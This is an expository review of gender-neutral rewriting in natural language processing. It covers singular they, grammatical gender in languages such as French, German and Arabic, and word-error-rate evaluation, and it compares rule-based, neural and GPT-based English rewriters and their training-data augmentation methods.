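# Gender-neutral rewriting models: singular they in English and the limits in languages with grammatical gender

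## What gender-neutral rewriting is and how languages mark gender

Gender-neutral rewriting is a natural language processing task in which a program takes a text that reveals the gender of the people in it and returns the same text without that information. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) defined the task for English and gave the example of rewriting "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" as "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". English systems from 2021 do this with error rates below 1%, but English is an easy case because few of its words mark gender.

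Gender-neutral rewriting takes a text with gendered wording and produces a text in the same language that removes the gender but keeps the rest of the meaning. Replacing "he" with "someone" would also remove the gender, but a reader could no longer tell when two mentions refer to the same person. A sentence with no gendered wording should stay unchanged.

Some researchers now prompt a general language model to remove gender from a text while preserving the rest of its meaning. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares language models with physicians on clinical triage, uses a prompt that changes "66-year-old male" to "66-year-old patient" and "he" to "they", and requires all other medical content to stay exactly as written. A rewrite can easily break this constraint. The prompt in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) also requires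 the meaning to stay the same, but it includes an instruction to replace stereotyped adjectives, so that "emotional woman" becomes "sentimental person". "Sentimental" doesn't mean the same as "emotional", so this rewrite changes the description along with the gender.

### Three tasks under one name

Papers on "gender rewriting" address different tasks. *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025), a study of French, defines it broadly enough to cover the whole field, as a task in which a program produces one or more alternative sentences that neutralise gender, use inclusive forms or switch to a different gender.

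Neutralising removes references to people's gender, so the text mentions neither women nor men. In French, *les lecteurs assidus* ("avid readers", in the masculine) can become *le lectorat assidu* ("the avid readership"), a collective noun that has the same form whoever the readers are. Inclusive forms instead mention every gender, often with a special sign. For example, *un·e professeur·e* shows the masculine and feminine of "a teacher" together. Paired forms like this make women visible in the text.

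Switching replaces one gender with another. *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2022) uses "gender rewriting" for this task alone. Its program takes an Arabic sentence and a target, such as a female speaker with a male listener, and changes the words that refer to those two people. In "I am going to my office", a man uses *dhahib* for "going" and a woman uses *dhahiba*. Earlier work on Arabic called the task reinflection, which means changing a word's grammatical form. Alhafni and colleagues found that name too narrow, and some of their pairs, such as "brother" and "sister", do need a different word. Researchers also switch gender in English, usually to test a model for bias. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses a prompt to switch the genders of chosen people in posts from an online forum about personal conflicts,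 with instructions to make as few changes as possible and leave everyone else's gender unchanged.

The word "gender-fair" causes similar confusion. Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, define it as marking all genders explicitly, but for ease of reading they also apply it to their English models, which produce neutral text. Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser (2016), in *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, use it both for neutral forms, such as "police officer" for "policeman", and for forms that name women and men, such as the German *Elektrikerinnen und Elektriker* ("female and male electricians") for the masculine alone. Their wider sense, which covers any form that avoids using the masculine for everybody, fits the literature better.

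### What people use it for

A writing aid can suggest neutral wording to someone drafting a job advertisement, one of the uses Sun and colleagues proposed. In machine translation, a rewriter can supply the versions a translation system leaves out. Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021), in *NeuTral Rewriter*, gave Bing and Google Translate an Armenian sentence whose pronoun has no gender, and both returned only "He opened the door". *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) describes a two-step remedy. A language model makes an all-neutral version of the English translation, and simple rules then derive all-female and all-male versions from it, so the user sees all three.

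Researchers also rewrite text to build or balance training data for other models. Finally, rewriting can hide gender. Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that authors could use it as a defence against systems that profile people from their writing, and the medical prompt above conceals the patient's gender.

### Where languages put gender

Some languages require more rewriting than others to make a text gender-neutral. Sczesny and colleagues divide languages into three types, based on which words mark a person's gender.

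| Type | Noun for a person | Pronoun | Articles and adjectives | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genderless | Turkish *öğrenci*, any student | *o*, "he" or "she" | no gender | Finnish |
| Natural gender | English *student*, any student | *he*, *she* | no gender | Swedish |
| Grammatical gender | German *Student* (masculine), *Studentin* (feminine) | *er*, *sie* | *eine kluge Studentin*, "a clever student", with feminine endings | French, Italian, Arabic |

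The borders between groups are less sharp than they appear in the table. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) sorts languages into five groups. Norwegian and Dutch have a separate group because they put nouns for things into gender classes but mostly use the same noun for a man and a woman in the same role, such as a teacher. Another group contains languages with only traces of gender, such as Basque. English also has a few gendered nouns, such as "fireman" and "actress", in addition to its gendered pronouns.

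A translator working from a genderless language into English who chooses "he" or "she" adds a gender that the source does not specify. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested how translation systems handle this, using 3,950 short texts in six genderless languages, including Persian, Finnish and Indonesian. In texts about leadership or professional success, Google Translate and GPT-4 chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones. Zahraei and Emami wanted "one" as the neutral English pronoun because "they" can also be plural.

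In a language with grammatical gender, every noun belongs to a class such as masculine or feminine, and other words change form to match it, which linguists call agreement. Doyen and Todirascu illustrate this with two French sentences that don't refer to people. "The registered mail was written" is *le courrier recommandé a été écrit*, and with "letter" in place of "mail" it is *la lettre recommandée a été écrite*. Changing the noun changes the article and the endings of the adjective and participle, and a pronoun in the next sentence also changes, from *il* to *elle*. English also has agreement, but in number, as in "he grows" and "they grow", and this is the only kind an English rewriter has to repair.

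Agreement can reveal a person's gender even where a sentence has no noun for that person. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) gives the example "I am happy", which in Italian is *sono contento* if the speaker is a man and *sono contenta* if the speaker is a woman. Some Italian adjectives, such as *sensibili* ("sensitive", plural), have the same form for both. In Arabic, verbs can also agree with a person's gender. "You played" ends in a different short vowel for a man than for a woman, but writers normally leave that vowel out, so the reader has to infer the gender from context.

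### The gender of a word and the gender of a person

Grammatical gender often has nothing to do with people. *Does Gender-Fair Language Pay Off?* points out that the word for "table" is masculine in German (*der Tisch*) and feminine in French (*la table*). When a noun refers to a person, its grammatical gender usually matches the person's gender. Gygax and colleagues list exceptions such as the German *das Mädchen* ("the girl"), which is neuter, and the French *la personne* ("the person"), which is feminine even when the person is a man. After *das Mädchen*, a German speaker may use either *es* ("it"), which agrees with the noun, or *sie* ("she"), which matches the girl's gender.

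A rewriter for such a language therefore has to distinguish nouns for living beings from nouns for things (animacy). It should change feminine endings on words that agree with "female teacher" but not on words that agree with "letter". Spelling is a poor guide to animacy, because the same ending can form both kinds of noun. Sczesny and colleagues note that the Polish ending *-ka* turns *nauczyciel* ("teacher") into *nauczycielka* ("female teacher"), but turns *marynarz* ("sailor") into *marynarka* ("jacket"). Animacy is one of several reasons why the English method fails in these languages.

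Even when a noun refers to people, its form may not show their gender. The generic masculine is a masculine form used for a mixed group or for a person of unknown gender. German *einige Lehrer* ("several teachers") can mean several men or a group of men and women, and older English used "he" for any user or applicant. Feminine forms refer only to women. Experiments have repeatedly found that readers of a generic masculine think more readily of men.

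Gygax and colleagues trace the history of this convention. Until the 17th century, French writers often named both sexes, as in *les auteurs et autrices* ("male and female authors"). Grammarians then promoted the masculine as the nobler gender. German grammars did not present masculine nouns as able to cover both sexes until the early 20th century. Because these nouns can mean either men or a mixed group, a rewriter may not be able to tell from the sentence alone which is meant. A neutral version of *einige Lehrer* loses nothing if the phrase meant a mixed group, but if it meant men, the neutral version drops a fact that the author had stated. The task requires dropping it, though the author may not want that.

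### Singular they

Singular "they" is an alternative to generic "he" in English. It refers to one person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, or whose own pronoun is "they". Mental Floss' *The 600-Year History of the Singular 'They'*, which relies on the linguist Dennis Baron, traces its use for a person of unspecified gender back to at least 1375, in the medieval poem *William and the Werewolf*. Plural "they" had then been in English for only about a century.

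Grammarians later turned against singular they. Ann Fisher wrote in her 18th-century *A New Grammar* that the masculine "comprehends both Male and Female", and Strunk and White's 20th-century handbook rejects singular they and recommends "he". Both are quoted on the website of the spelling and grammar checker Antidote (2016). The usual objection is that a plural pronoun cannot refer to one person. Baron answers on a University of Illinois blog that "you" was once plural too and has been used for one person for hundreds of years.

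Style guides were slow to accept singular they and treated its two uses differently. The Chicago Manual of Style, a standard reference for American publishers, recommended a "revival" of singular they in a footnote in 1993, as its principal reviser recalls in Harper, *5 Changes That Matter From The Chicago Manual of Style, 18th Edition*. Its 2017 edition was more guarded. According to The Chicago Manual of Style's *Chicago Style for the Singular They* (2017), that edition approved the generic use mainly for informal writing and the other use for all kinds of writing. The Associated Press accepted singular they in the same year.

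The seventh edition of the American Psychological Association's manual then endorsed both uses. According to Indiana University Libraries' *Style Guide for Gender-Inclusive Writing*, in 2021 it was still the only one of the three main academic guides to fully endorse the generic use. Chicago followed in 2024. Harper says the new edition recommends "they" when the writer does not know a person's gender, when it does not matter, or when the writer has to hide it to protect the person's privacy. Hiding a person's gender is closest to what a rewriter does, because whoever wrote "he grows up" usually knew the gender.

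### How to score a rewrite

Most English studies measure a rewriter by its word error rate (WER). A person first writes the correct neutral version, the reference. The evaluators then count the fewest word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that turn the program's output into the reference, and divide by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The reference for the fireman sentence has eleven words. If a program returns the sentence unchanged, correcting it takes four substitutions: "his" to "their", "fireman" to "firefighter", "he" to "they" and "grows" to "grow". The score is therefore 4/11, or 36%, where lower is better. If the program makes every change except the last, leaving "they grows", it scores 1/11, or 9%.

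The 36% is the "no rewriting" baseline, the score of a program that leaves the sentence unchanged. Ordinary sentences contain fewer gendered words than this one, so their baselines are lower. Sun and colleagues report 12.40% for their 500 test sentences. Vanmassenhove and colleagues report 14.09% for film subtitles, 11.02% for Reddit posts and 8.76% for artificial sentences.

Readers need these figures to interpret the results. A WER of 6% means that roughly 94 words in 100 are right, but if the baseline, the WER of the unchanged text, is 12%, a program could reach 6% by making only half of the necessary changes. Amrhein and colleagues use a second set of 500 sentences that contain nothing to rewrite, so the baseline is zero and any error comes from a needless change.

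Some studies also report BLEU, a machine translation score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of words the output shares with the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. BLEU even more clearly needs a baseline, because Sun and colleagues' sentences already score 90.32 before any rewriting.

Both measures depend on one person's choice of reference. For a single person, Vanmassenhove and colleagues wrote "themselves" and Sun and colleagues wrote "themself", so Amrhein and colleagues had to convert one into the other before comparing the systems. WER also gives every wrong word the same weight. A leftover "he" reveals the child's gender and defeats the purpose of the rewrite, but it adds 9% to the WER, the same as "they grows", a grammatical error that doesn't reveal gender.

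## Rule-based rewriting of English pronouns, verbs and nouns

In 2021, Sun et al. and Vanmassenhove et al. each built an English rewriter from hand-written rules and used its output to train a neural model. The rules replace gendered pronouns, make verbs agree with the new pronouns, and swap gendered nouns for neutral ones. Both systems use existing language tools when a rule depends on the sentence's grammar, and these tools cause most of the systems' errors.

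### Pronouns

English has so few gendered pronouns that one table covers them, including the contractions that need a decision.

| Use | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | she | they |
| Object | him | her | them |
| Possessive before a noun | his | her | their |
| Possessive standing alone | his | hers | theirs |
| Reflexive | himself | herself | themselves or themself |
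| Contraction of "is" | he's | she's | they're |
| Contraction of "has" | he's | she's | they've |

Most of these words have only one replacement. "He" and "she" always become "they", so a program can find and replace them with a simple search pattern, without looking at the rest of the sentence. The difficult words have two possible replacements. "Her" becomes "their" in "This is her pen" but "them" in "This pen belongs to her". "His" becomes "their" before a noun and "theirs" when it stands alone, as in "The pen is his". "She's" becomes "they're" if it means "she is" and "they've" if it means "she has".

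For these words, Sun and colleagues' program writes out every possible version of the sentence and uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to choose between them. It keeps the version with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n words, where p is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the words before it:

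perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(word i | words 1 to i−1) )

If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. GPT-2 works with pieces of words, but the calculation is the same. "Pen" is likely after "This is their" and very unlikely after "This is them", so the first version has the lower perplexity and the program picks it. The number of versions doubles with each ambiguous word, so a sentence with three ambiguous words has eight versions.

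Vanmassenhove and colleagues look at the original sentence instead. Their program uses the tagger and parser in Stanza, a Stanford University toolkit. The tagger labels each word with its part of speech, and the parser works out how the words depend on each other. If "her" belongs to a following noun, the program writes "their"; otherwise it writes "them".

Both methods can make mistakes when a sentence allows two readings. Vanmassenhove and colleagues' rules turned "saw her run" into "saw their run", as if "run" were a noun. English distinguishes "saw him run" from "saw his run", but "her" is both the object and the possessive form. This helps explain why Sun and colleagues found more errors in feminine sentences than in masculine ones. They noticed that in some contexts GPT-2 had difficulty choosing between "their" and "them" to replace "her".

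### Verbs

A rewriter has to change "he grows" to "they grow" but leave any verb with a different subject unchanged. In "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", "is" stays because its subject is "dream". One of Sun and colleagues' test sentences is a headline in which a Manchester United "boss admits" that a failure "could cost him his job". The rewrite changes "him his job" to "them their job" but keeps "admits" singular because its subject is "boss", even though "boss" and "him" refer to the same person.

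Sun and colleagues find each verb's subject with the parser in spaCy, an open-source language library. Their program marks each verb whose subject is "he" or "she" and converts it to the plural with a list of rules. It also handles questions in which the verb comes first, so "Does she know what happened to her friend?" becomes "Do they know what happened to their friend?"

The parser also causes errors. Sun and colleagues' program rewrote "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" as "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark". "Dances" can also be a plural noun, and here it has no "she" directly in front of it. The parser gave it the wrong part of speech, so the program didn't treat it as a verb.

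Vanmassenhove and colleagues use LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, to correct the verbs. Replacing "he" with "they" produces agreement errors such as "they grows", which grammar checkers already correct, so the program needs no verb rules of its own. However, the checker has to infer the original verb and can get it wrong. The rules turned "He's worked" into "They are worked", treating "'s" as "is" when it stood for "has".

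Grammar correction software can also mistake singular they for an error. In *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) tested three neural correction systems on 195 sentences, first with "he" or "she" and then with singular they. With singular they, all three scored 6.2 to 9.5 percentage points lower on F0.5, a measure that penalises needless corrections more heavily than missed ones. Typical mistakes were changing "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists" and "I asked Alex their phone number" to "I asked Alex his phone number". A correction tool run after a rewrite can therefore undo it, though these figures don't measure the rewriter, since LanguageTool wasn't among the three systems.

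Lund and colleagues at the writing-software company Grammarly used a third set of rules to produce their singular they sentences. Their program first finds all the words that refer to the same person (coreference resolution). It replaces the pronoun only if one of those words is clearly singular, such as a name or a singular noun, so that "they" cannot be read as plural. The spaCy parser then finds the verbs, and another library supplies the plural forms. Adding 50,000 such sentences to the training data of one correction system reduced the gap between the two versions of the test from 5.86 points to 1.4. A linguist who checked the corrections by hand found that the number of sentences in which the system had pluralised or gendered the person fell from 32 to 8.

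### One sentence through both systems

The sentence "She's lost her keys, and the spare set is hers too" needs most of these steps. In Sun and colleagues' method, "hers" has only one replacement, "theirs". "She's" and "her" have two each, which gives four versions of the first half:

- They're lost their keys
- They're lost them keys
- They've lost their keys
- They've lost them keys

Only the third is grammatical, so GPT-2 should give it the lowest perplexity. The parser then checks the verbs. "Lost" has the same form after "they've" as after "she's", and "is" stays singular because its subject is "set". The result is "They've lost their keys, and the spare set is theirs too".

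To rewrite "She's lost her keys", Vanmassenhove and colleagues' method uses a tagger and parser to identify "her" as a possessive belonging to "keys", and changes it to "their". "Hers" becomes "theirs". "She" becomes "they", but "'s" doesn't fit a plural pronoun, so the grammar checker has to change it to "have" to produce "They have lost their keys". "She's lost" has the same structure as "He's worked", so the method could also produce "They are lost their keys".

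### Nouns

Unlike pronouns, gendered nouns such as "fireman" are not a closed set, and each needs its own replacement. Sun and colleagues' program uses a list of eleven replacements, which they describe as far from complete. These include "humanity" for "mankind", "flight attendant" for "stewardess" and "weather reporter" for "weatherman". The printed list mistakenly pairs the singular "policewoman" with the plural "police officers", so a program that followed it exactly would turn "She is a policewoman" into "They are a police officers".

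Such a short list misses common words. In *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) counted nouns with gendered endings in a 200-million-token sample of web text. "Spokesman" was the most frequent, with 44,004 occurrences, followed by "spokeswoman" with 14,044. Sun and colleagues' list includes "spokesman" but omits "spokeswoman", as well as "congressman" and "businessman", which each occurred more than 3,800 times.

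Vanmassenhove and colleagues list 91 pairs of gendered words and neutral replacements, including "waitress" to "server". Bartl and Leavy expanded this to 692 pairs by searching their sample for words that begin or end with "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl", along with "-manship" and "-womanship". Matching by spelling alone produced many false matches, among them "german", "ramen" and the surname "zimmerman". They counted words beginning with "man" only if a hyphen followed, to avoid many more false matches such as "manager" and "mandate". A first manual check left 663 words. They then compared these with an online dictionary and checked them manually again, which left about 350. Adding plurals roughly doubled that number.

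They then had to choose or invent neutral replacements. Replacing "-man" with "-person" works for "chairman" but not for "fireman" or "policeman", which already have neutral equivalents. For other words they used a compound ("crewman" to "crew member"), a synonym ("hitman" to "assassin") or a noun made from the verb ("huntsman" to "hunter"). Dropping a prefix is often enough, so "man-crush" becomes "crush". They chose one replacement per word to keep the process simple, and say their choices are not definitive because "no official list exists".

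Replacing a noun can also require changing the article before it. "A hitman" has to become "an assassin", but a program that swaps only the noun would write "a assassin". *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), which uses 52 sets of role nouns to test which forms language models prefer, avoids the problem by keeping only sets whose members all take the same article. Bartl and Leavy didn't replace words inside named entities, so a film title such as *Anchorman* would stay intact.

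### Contested choices

A word list gives one replacement per word, but style authorities disagree about several replacements, such as "actor" for "actress". Maggio, in *Unspinning the Spin*, a language guide from the Women's Media Center, recommends "actor" for everyone except women who call themselves actresses, and notes that "actor" referred to both sexes for about 75 years before "actress" appeared. The European Parliament (2018) accepts "actor" for both but keeps "actress" where the person's gender is relevant. Kutztown University's *KU Style Guide* keeps "actress" only in stories about the Oscars, Emmys and Tonys, which use the word in their awards. A word list can't apply these exceptions because they depend on the person or the subject of the text.

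It is also debatable whether "actor" is neutral. UW–Madison's editorial guide, citing the Associated Press, describes it as a masculine noun that English speakers use generically. Some readers of "They are an actor" may therefore still picture a man, which is less likely with "firefighter".

Sun and colleagues replaced "chairman" with "chair", while Vanmassenhove and colleagues chose "chairperson". The latter say they follow the European Parliament's guidelines, but the English section advises against "chairperson" because people have tended to use it only for women. An earlier section lists it as an acceptable alternative. The guidelines also state that nobody has successfully proposed a neutral term for "waiter" or "waitress", so "server" is not one of their recommendations.

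Style advice changes quickly. James and Rawlins (2024), in *Gender-specific and gender-neutral language trends in the AP Stylebook*, compared editions of the Associated Press's guide for journalists with a corpus of online news from 2010 to 2021. In 2011 the guide told journalists not to use "coined words such as chairperson or spokesperson". By 2022 it recommended both, unless an organisation specifies another title. News writers often changed their usage before the guide did. "Business owner" became more common than "businessman" in 2020, two years before the edition in which James and Rawlins found a rule on the subject. But a businessman may be an employee, so automatically replacing the word with "business owner" can change the facts.

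Every text with a reflexive pronoun requires a choice between "themselves" and "themself". Vanmassenhove and colleagues chose "themselves", saying that the American Psychological Association prefers it, but the association accepts both, according to Out's *The American Psychological Association has endorsed the use of the singular "they"* (2019). The European Parliament recommends "themselves" for now because it considers "themself" not yet established. The 2017 Chicago Manual, as quoted by the language site Quick and Dirty Tips, allows "themself" for one person and notes that some people will prefer "themselves".

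Merriam-Webster dates the use of "themself" for one person to around 1450, and that of "themselves" to 1529. "Themself" is now rare in edited text, except for people whose pronoun is "they". Lund and colleagues chose it because it makes a singular reading more likely. That is a good reason for a rewriter to use it too, since replacing "himself" with "themselves" loses the information that the pronoun refers to one person. For formal documents, "themselves" is still the safer choice because more readers and editors accept it.

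### Test sets and scores

Sun and colleagues tested their rules against human rewrites of 500 sentences. They took equal numbers from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes, with as many masculine as feminine sentences from each source. The balance matters because a program that handled "his" well and "her" badly could still score well on a mostly masculine test. Each sentence is about only one person, so the score doesn't cover sentences about several people.

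Vanmassenhove and colleagues used three test sets. WinoBias+ contains 3,167 artificial sentences from WinoBias, each with a gender-neutral version. WinoBias tests whether programs link a pronoun to the correct one of two occupations. The other two sets each contain 500 natural sentences, one from the film subtitles in OpenSubtitles and the other from Reddit. The table compares the word error rate of the rules with that of the unchanged text.

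| System | Test set | Unchanged text | After the rules | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Five sources | 12.40% | 0.63% | 95% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | WinoBias+ | 8.76% | 0.06% | 99% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | OpenSubtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 97% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | Reddit | 11.02% | 0.52% | 95% |

The rules make most of the changes these sentences need. An error rate of 0.63% means about one wrong word in 160. If sentences average twenty words and no sentence has two errors, about one sentence in eight contains a mistake. That is good enough for producing training data or for suggestions that a writer will check, but someone who publishes the output without reading it would soon print an error.

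The error rate on WinoBias+ is about one wrong word in 1,700, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate on ordinary writing because the dataset's sentences are tidy and similar, which makes them easy to parse. The error rate is seven to nine times higher on subtitles and Reddit posts, where people use more contractions, fragments and slang.

Nearly three-quarters of the mistakes that Sun and colleagues' rules made involved pronouns or verbs, such as a wrong replacement for "her" or a verb that the parser missed. The errors quoted from Vanmassenhove and colleagues' system also involve pronouns or verbs. A noun missing from the list of gendered nouns does more harm, because a sentence like "They are a spokeswoman" is grammatical and still identifies a woman.

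The scores can't show which word is better in contested cases, such as "chair" or "chairperson", because each team tested its program against reference sentences that follow that team's own conventions.

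## Neural rewriters for English and where their training data comes from

The rewriting rules of Sun et al. and Vanmassenhove et al. are accurate, but they need a parser and other language tools for every text. Each team therefore ran its rules over a large body of text and trained a neural network on the results. These networks turn gendered sentences into neutral ones in a single step, without a parser.

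A network can also avoid some of the mistakes in its training data. Sun and colleagues' rules produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", but the network trained on the rules' output wrote "dance". The parser misreads a verb only occasionally, so the network probably trained on far more correct verbs than wrong ones and learned the common pattern.

### What the network learns from

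Both teams used a sequence-to-sequence Transformer, a type of neural network common in machine translation. It has two halves. The encoder reads the whole input sentence and turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. The decoder then writes the output one piece at a time, using those numbers and the pieces it has already written. For an input S and an output T made of the pieces t1 to tn, the network's probability for the output is:

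p(T | S) = p(t1 | S) × p(t2 | t1, S) × … × p(tn | t1 … tn−1, S)

Training adjusts the network until it assigns a high probability to the outputs in the training pairs. These networks are small, with six layers in each half, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained theirs in 6.2 hours.

Neural rewriters are hard to train because they need a great many sentence pairs, and people rarely write the same sentence once with "he" and once with "they". In 2023, Amrhein and colleagues knew of only one English exception, a collection of 100,000 text segments from crowd workers. Everyone else has had to generate at least one side of each pair automatically.

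### Forward augmentation

Forward augmentation starts from real gendered text and produces the neutral version automatically. Sun and colleagues began with 100 million sentences from Wikipedia. They kept sentences that contained masculine or feminine pronouns, but not both, since a sentence with both would refer to at least two people. This left 15 million sentences, and they used the rules to produce a neutral version of each.

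They then added two other kinds of pair. The first kind, which makes up 30% of the training data, has the same sentence on both sides, with no gendered words. Without these pairs, the network might learn to change every sentence. The second kind swaps the gender of the input and keeps the output, so "He lost his keys" and "She lost her keys" are both paired with "They lost their keys". Both additions improved the results.

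Vanmassenhove and colleagues used less text, 2,259,386 sentences posted on Reddit in the second half of 2019. They chose sentences so that each of the eight gendered pronoun forms appeared in roughly an eighth of them or more. Their network has the same design as Sun and colleagues', which makes the difference in results more surprising.

| Team | Test set | Rules | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Five sources | 0.63% | 0.99% |
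| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | WinoBias+ | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | OpenSubtitles | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | Reddit | 0.52% | 0.02% |

The figures are word error rates. Sun and colleagues' network did slightly worse than the rules it learned from, while Vanmassenhove and colleagues' network did better than its rules on every test set.

### Why the two teams got opposite results

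Vanmassenhove and colleagues suggest that their rules were cleaner and so produced better training data. Their rules did score slightly better on natural text, but the two sets of rules were tested on different sentences. Such a small difference doesn't explain why one network outperformed the rules that generated its training data and the other didn't.

The type of text explains more of the gap between the network and the rules. Rules leave most of a sentence alone, but a network has to write out the whole sentence again. Sun and colleagues trained the network on Wikipedia sentences and tested it partly on Twitter and Reddit posts, which are full of symbols that Wikipedia rarely uses. Nearly half of the network's mistakes involved spaces, emoji and characters such as @ and %. In one case it changed the pronouns in "him his job" correctly but ran the last two words together as "theirjob".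 If these mistakes affected about as many words each as the others, they account for nearly 0.5 points of the network's 0.99% error rate. That is more than the 0.36 points between the network and the rules, so the network was probably about as good as the rules on pronouns and verbs.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained their network on Reddit text, and it made six errors in 500 Reddit sentences, none of them in a pronoun or verb. Four were deleted spaces, which the word error rate doesn't count, and two involved emoji or other characters missing from the training data. On film subtitles, which it had not been trained on, it made eight errors, five of them in verb agreement. Their rule-based rewriter made 43 errors on the Reddit sentences and 24 on the subtitles.

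The balance of pronouns in the training data may also matter. About 70% of the gendered sentences in Wikipedia were masculine, and Sun and colleagues' network made more mistakes on feminine sentences. The team used gender-swapped pairs to correct the imbalance, but thought that more real feminine sentences would help further. Vanmassenhove and colleagues balanced the pronouns from the start.

The 0.02% error rate is low partly because of how the test was built. Amrhein and colleagues found that the reference sentences in Vanmassenhove and colleagues' test sets included grammar corrections unrelated to gender. The network made such corrections too, because a grammar checker had helped to write its training data. Amrhein and colleagues wrote new references that change only the gendered wording, and corrected some human errors. The network's error rate on Reddit rose from 0.02% to 0.75% when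 measured against the new references. A gender-neutral rewriter should leave the rest of the text unchanged, even if a writer might welcome the extra corrections.

### Backward augmentation

Amrhein and colleagues reversed the direction with backward augmentation, which starts from real neutral text and automatically produces a gendered version. They searched a large collection of web text and selected 5 million sentences containing neutral words from the earlier teams' lists. They then applied reversed rules to create the gendered inputs. For example, such rules can turn "The firefighter forgot their helmet" into "The fireman forgot his helmet" and "The firewoman forgot her helmet". The network learns to turn both back into the original sentence. As in the earlier work, the team added unchanged copies of the neutral sentences, and sentences with nothing to rewrite made up 30% of the data.

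Pronouns are easier to convert from neutral to gendered than the other way around. Replacing "her" with a neutral pronoun requires choosing between "them" and "their", but each neutral pronoun has only one feminine and one masculine equivalent. "Their" becomes "her" or "his", and "them" becomes "her" or "him". Rules for this conversion still need a parser to find the verbs, because "they grow" has to become "he grows".

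The main advantage is that a person wrote the output side of every pair. The network is trained to reproduce that side, so it learns any mistakes there. If rules write the outputs and miss verbs like "dances" often enough, the network will learn to leave those verbs unchanged. A mistake on the input side does less harm. The word list pairs "anchor" with "anchorman", so a simple lookup would turn "The ship dropped anchor" into "The ship dropped anchorman". The network would then learn to change this nonsense back into a correct sentence, which it will never need to do in use. Research on machine translation has similarly found that pairs with a human-written output and a machine-made input tend to train better systems than the reverse.

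To test the idea fairly, Amrhein and colleagues also built a forward system with the same network design and web collection, and the combined word lists of the two earlier teams. The table gives word error rates on the corrected references.

| System | Sun and colleagues' set | OpenSubtitles | Reddit | WinoBias+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 10.72% | 14.03% | 10.85% | 8.70% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.57% | – | – | – |
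| Vanmassenhove and colleagues | – | 0.43% | 0.75% | 0.09% |
| Amrhein and colleagues, forward | 0.42% | 0.30% | 0.46% | 0.05% |
| Amrhein and colleagues, backward | 0.43% | 0.24% | 0.40% | 0.04% |

The last two rows differ only in the direction of augmentation, which has a tiny effect. English rules make so few mistakes that forward augmentation adds little noise to the outputs, so the backward method has little to improve. Backward augmentation should help more in languages where good rules are hard to write, which is why Amrhein and colleagues developed it. Both of their systems also left all 500 sentences that needed no rewriting unchanged.

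The 2021 networks are hard to check. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) wanted to include both in a comparison in *GATE X-E*, but they couldn't get access to Sun and colleagues' network or reproduce Vanmassenhove and colleagues' results, so they tested only Sun and colleagues' rules.

### Asking a general model to rewrite

A general language model needs no training pairs because it can follow an instruction to rewrite a text. Rarrick and colleagues at Microsoft told GPT-3.5 Turbo to change all gendered pronouns to singular they and leave everything else alone. One version of the prompt contained only this instruction, and the other added five examples. They tested both on English translations from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian in which only pronouns marked gender. The table compares the version with examples to Sun and colleagues' rules. "Exact" is the share of sentences that match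 the human reference word for word.

| Translated from | Rules, exact | GPT-3.5, exact | Rules, WER | GPT-3.5, WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96.16% | 98.90% | 0.53% | 0.44% |
| Hungarian | 96.14% | 97.00% | 0.53% | 1.20% |
| Finnish | 95.24% | 96.77% | 0.62% | 1.54% |
| Persian | 94.43% | 97.84% | 0.65% | 1.01% |

GPT-3.5 got more sentences completely right in all four sets, but its word error rate was worse in three of them. The rules usually got one word wrong when they failed, whereas GPT-3.5's failures often involved rephrasing. For example, it changed "older than I" to "older than me" and dropped "I believe that" from a parliamentary speech. Without examples in the prompt, it made 169 errors across the four sets. Of these, 73 were changes unrelated to gender and 41 were replies that there was nothing to change, including one to "He has no capacity to be a teacher".

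Some of the unrelated changes improve the English, but an editor who asked only for neutral pronouns would still have to find and check them. Rarrick and colleagues avoided this problem when they used GPT-3.5 to switch between masculine and feminine pronouns. Their program kept the original sentence and used the model's neutral version only to determine what an ambiguous "her" or "his" meant. It discarded the model's other changes, and between 98.4% and 99.5% of the sentences were exactly right. A neutral rewriter could limit a model's changes in a similar way.

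GPT-4 did well on pronouns but much less well on nouns. Rarrick and colleagues gave it the source sentence, the English translation and a long prompt with worked examples. It had to make the wording about a person neutral only if the source left that person's gender open. In sentences about men or about women where only pronouns marked gender, 98% to 99% of its neutral versions matched the reference exactly. In those with gendered nouns, the figure fell to between 53% and 76%. Part of the drop comes from strict scoring, since "Chairperson" counted as wrong where the reference had "Honored President". But an annotator who examined the failures in the Turkish set found that just over half of the errors in neutral versions of sentences with gendered nouns were nouns that GPT-4 should have changed and didn't.

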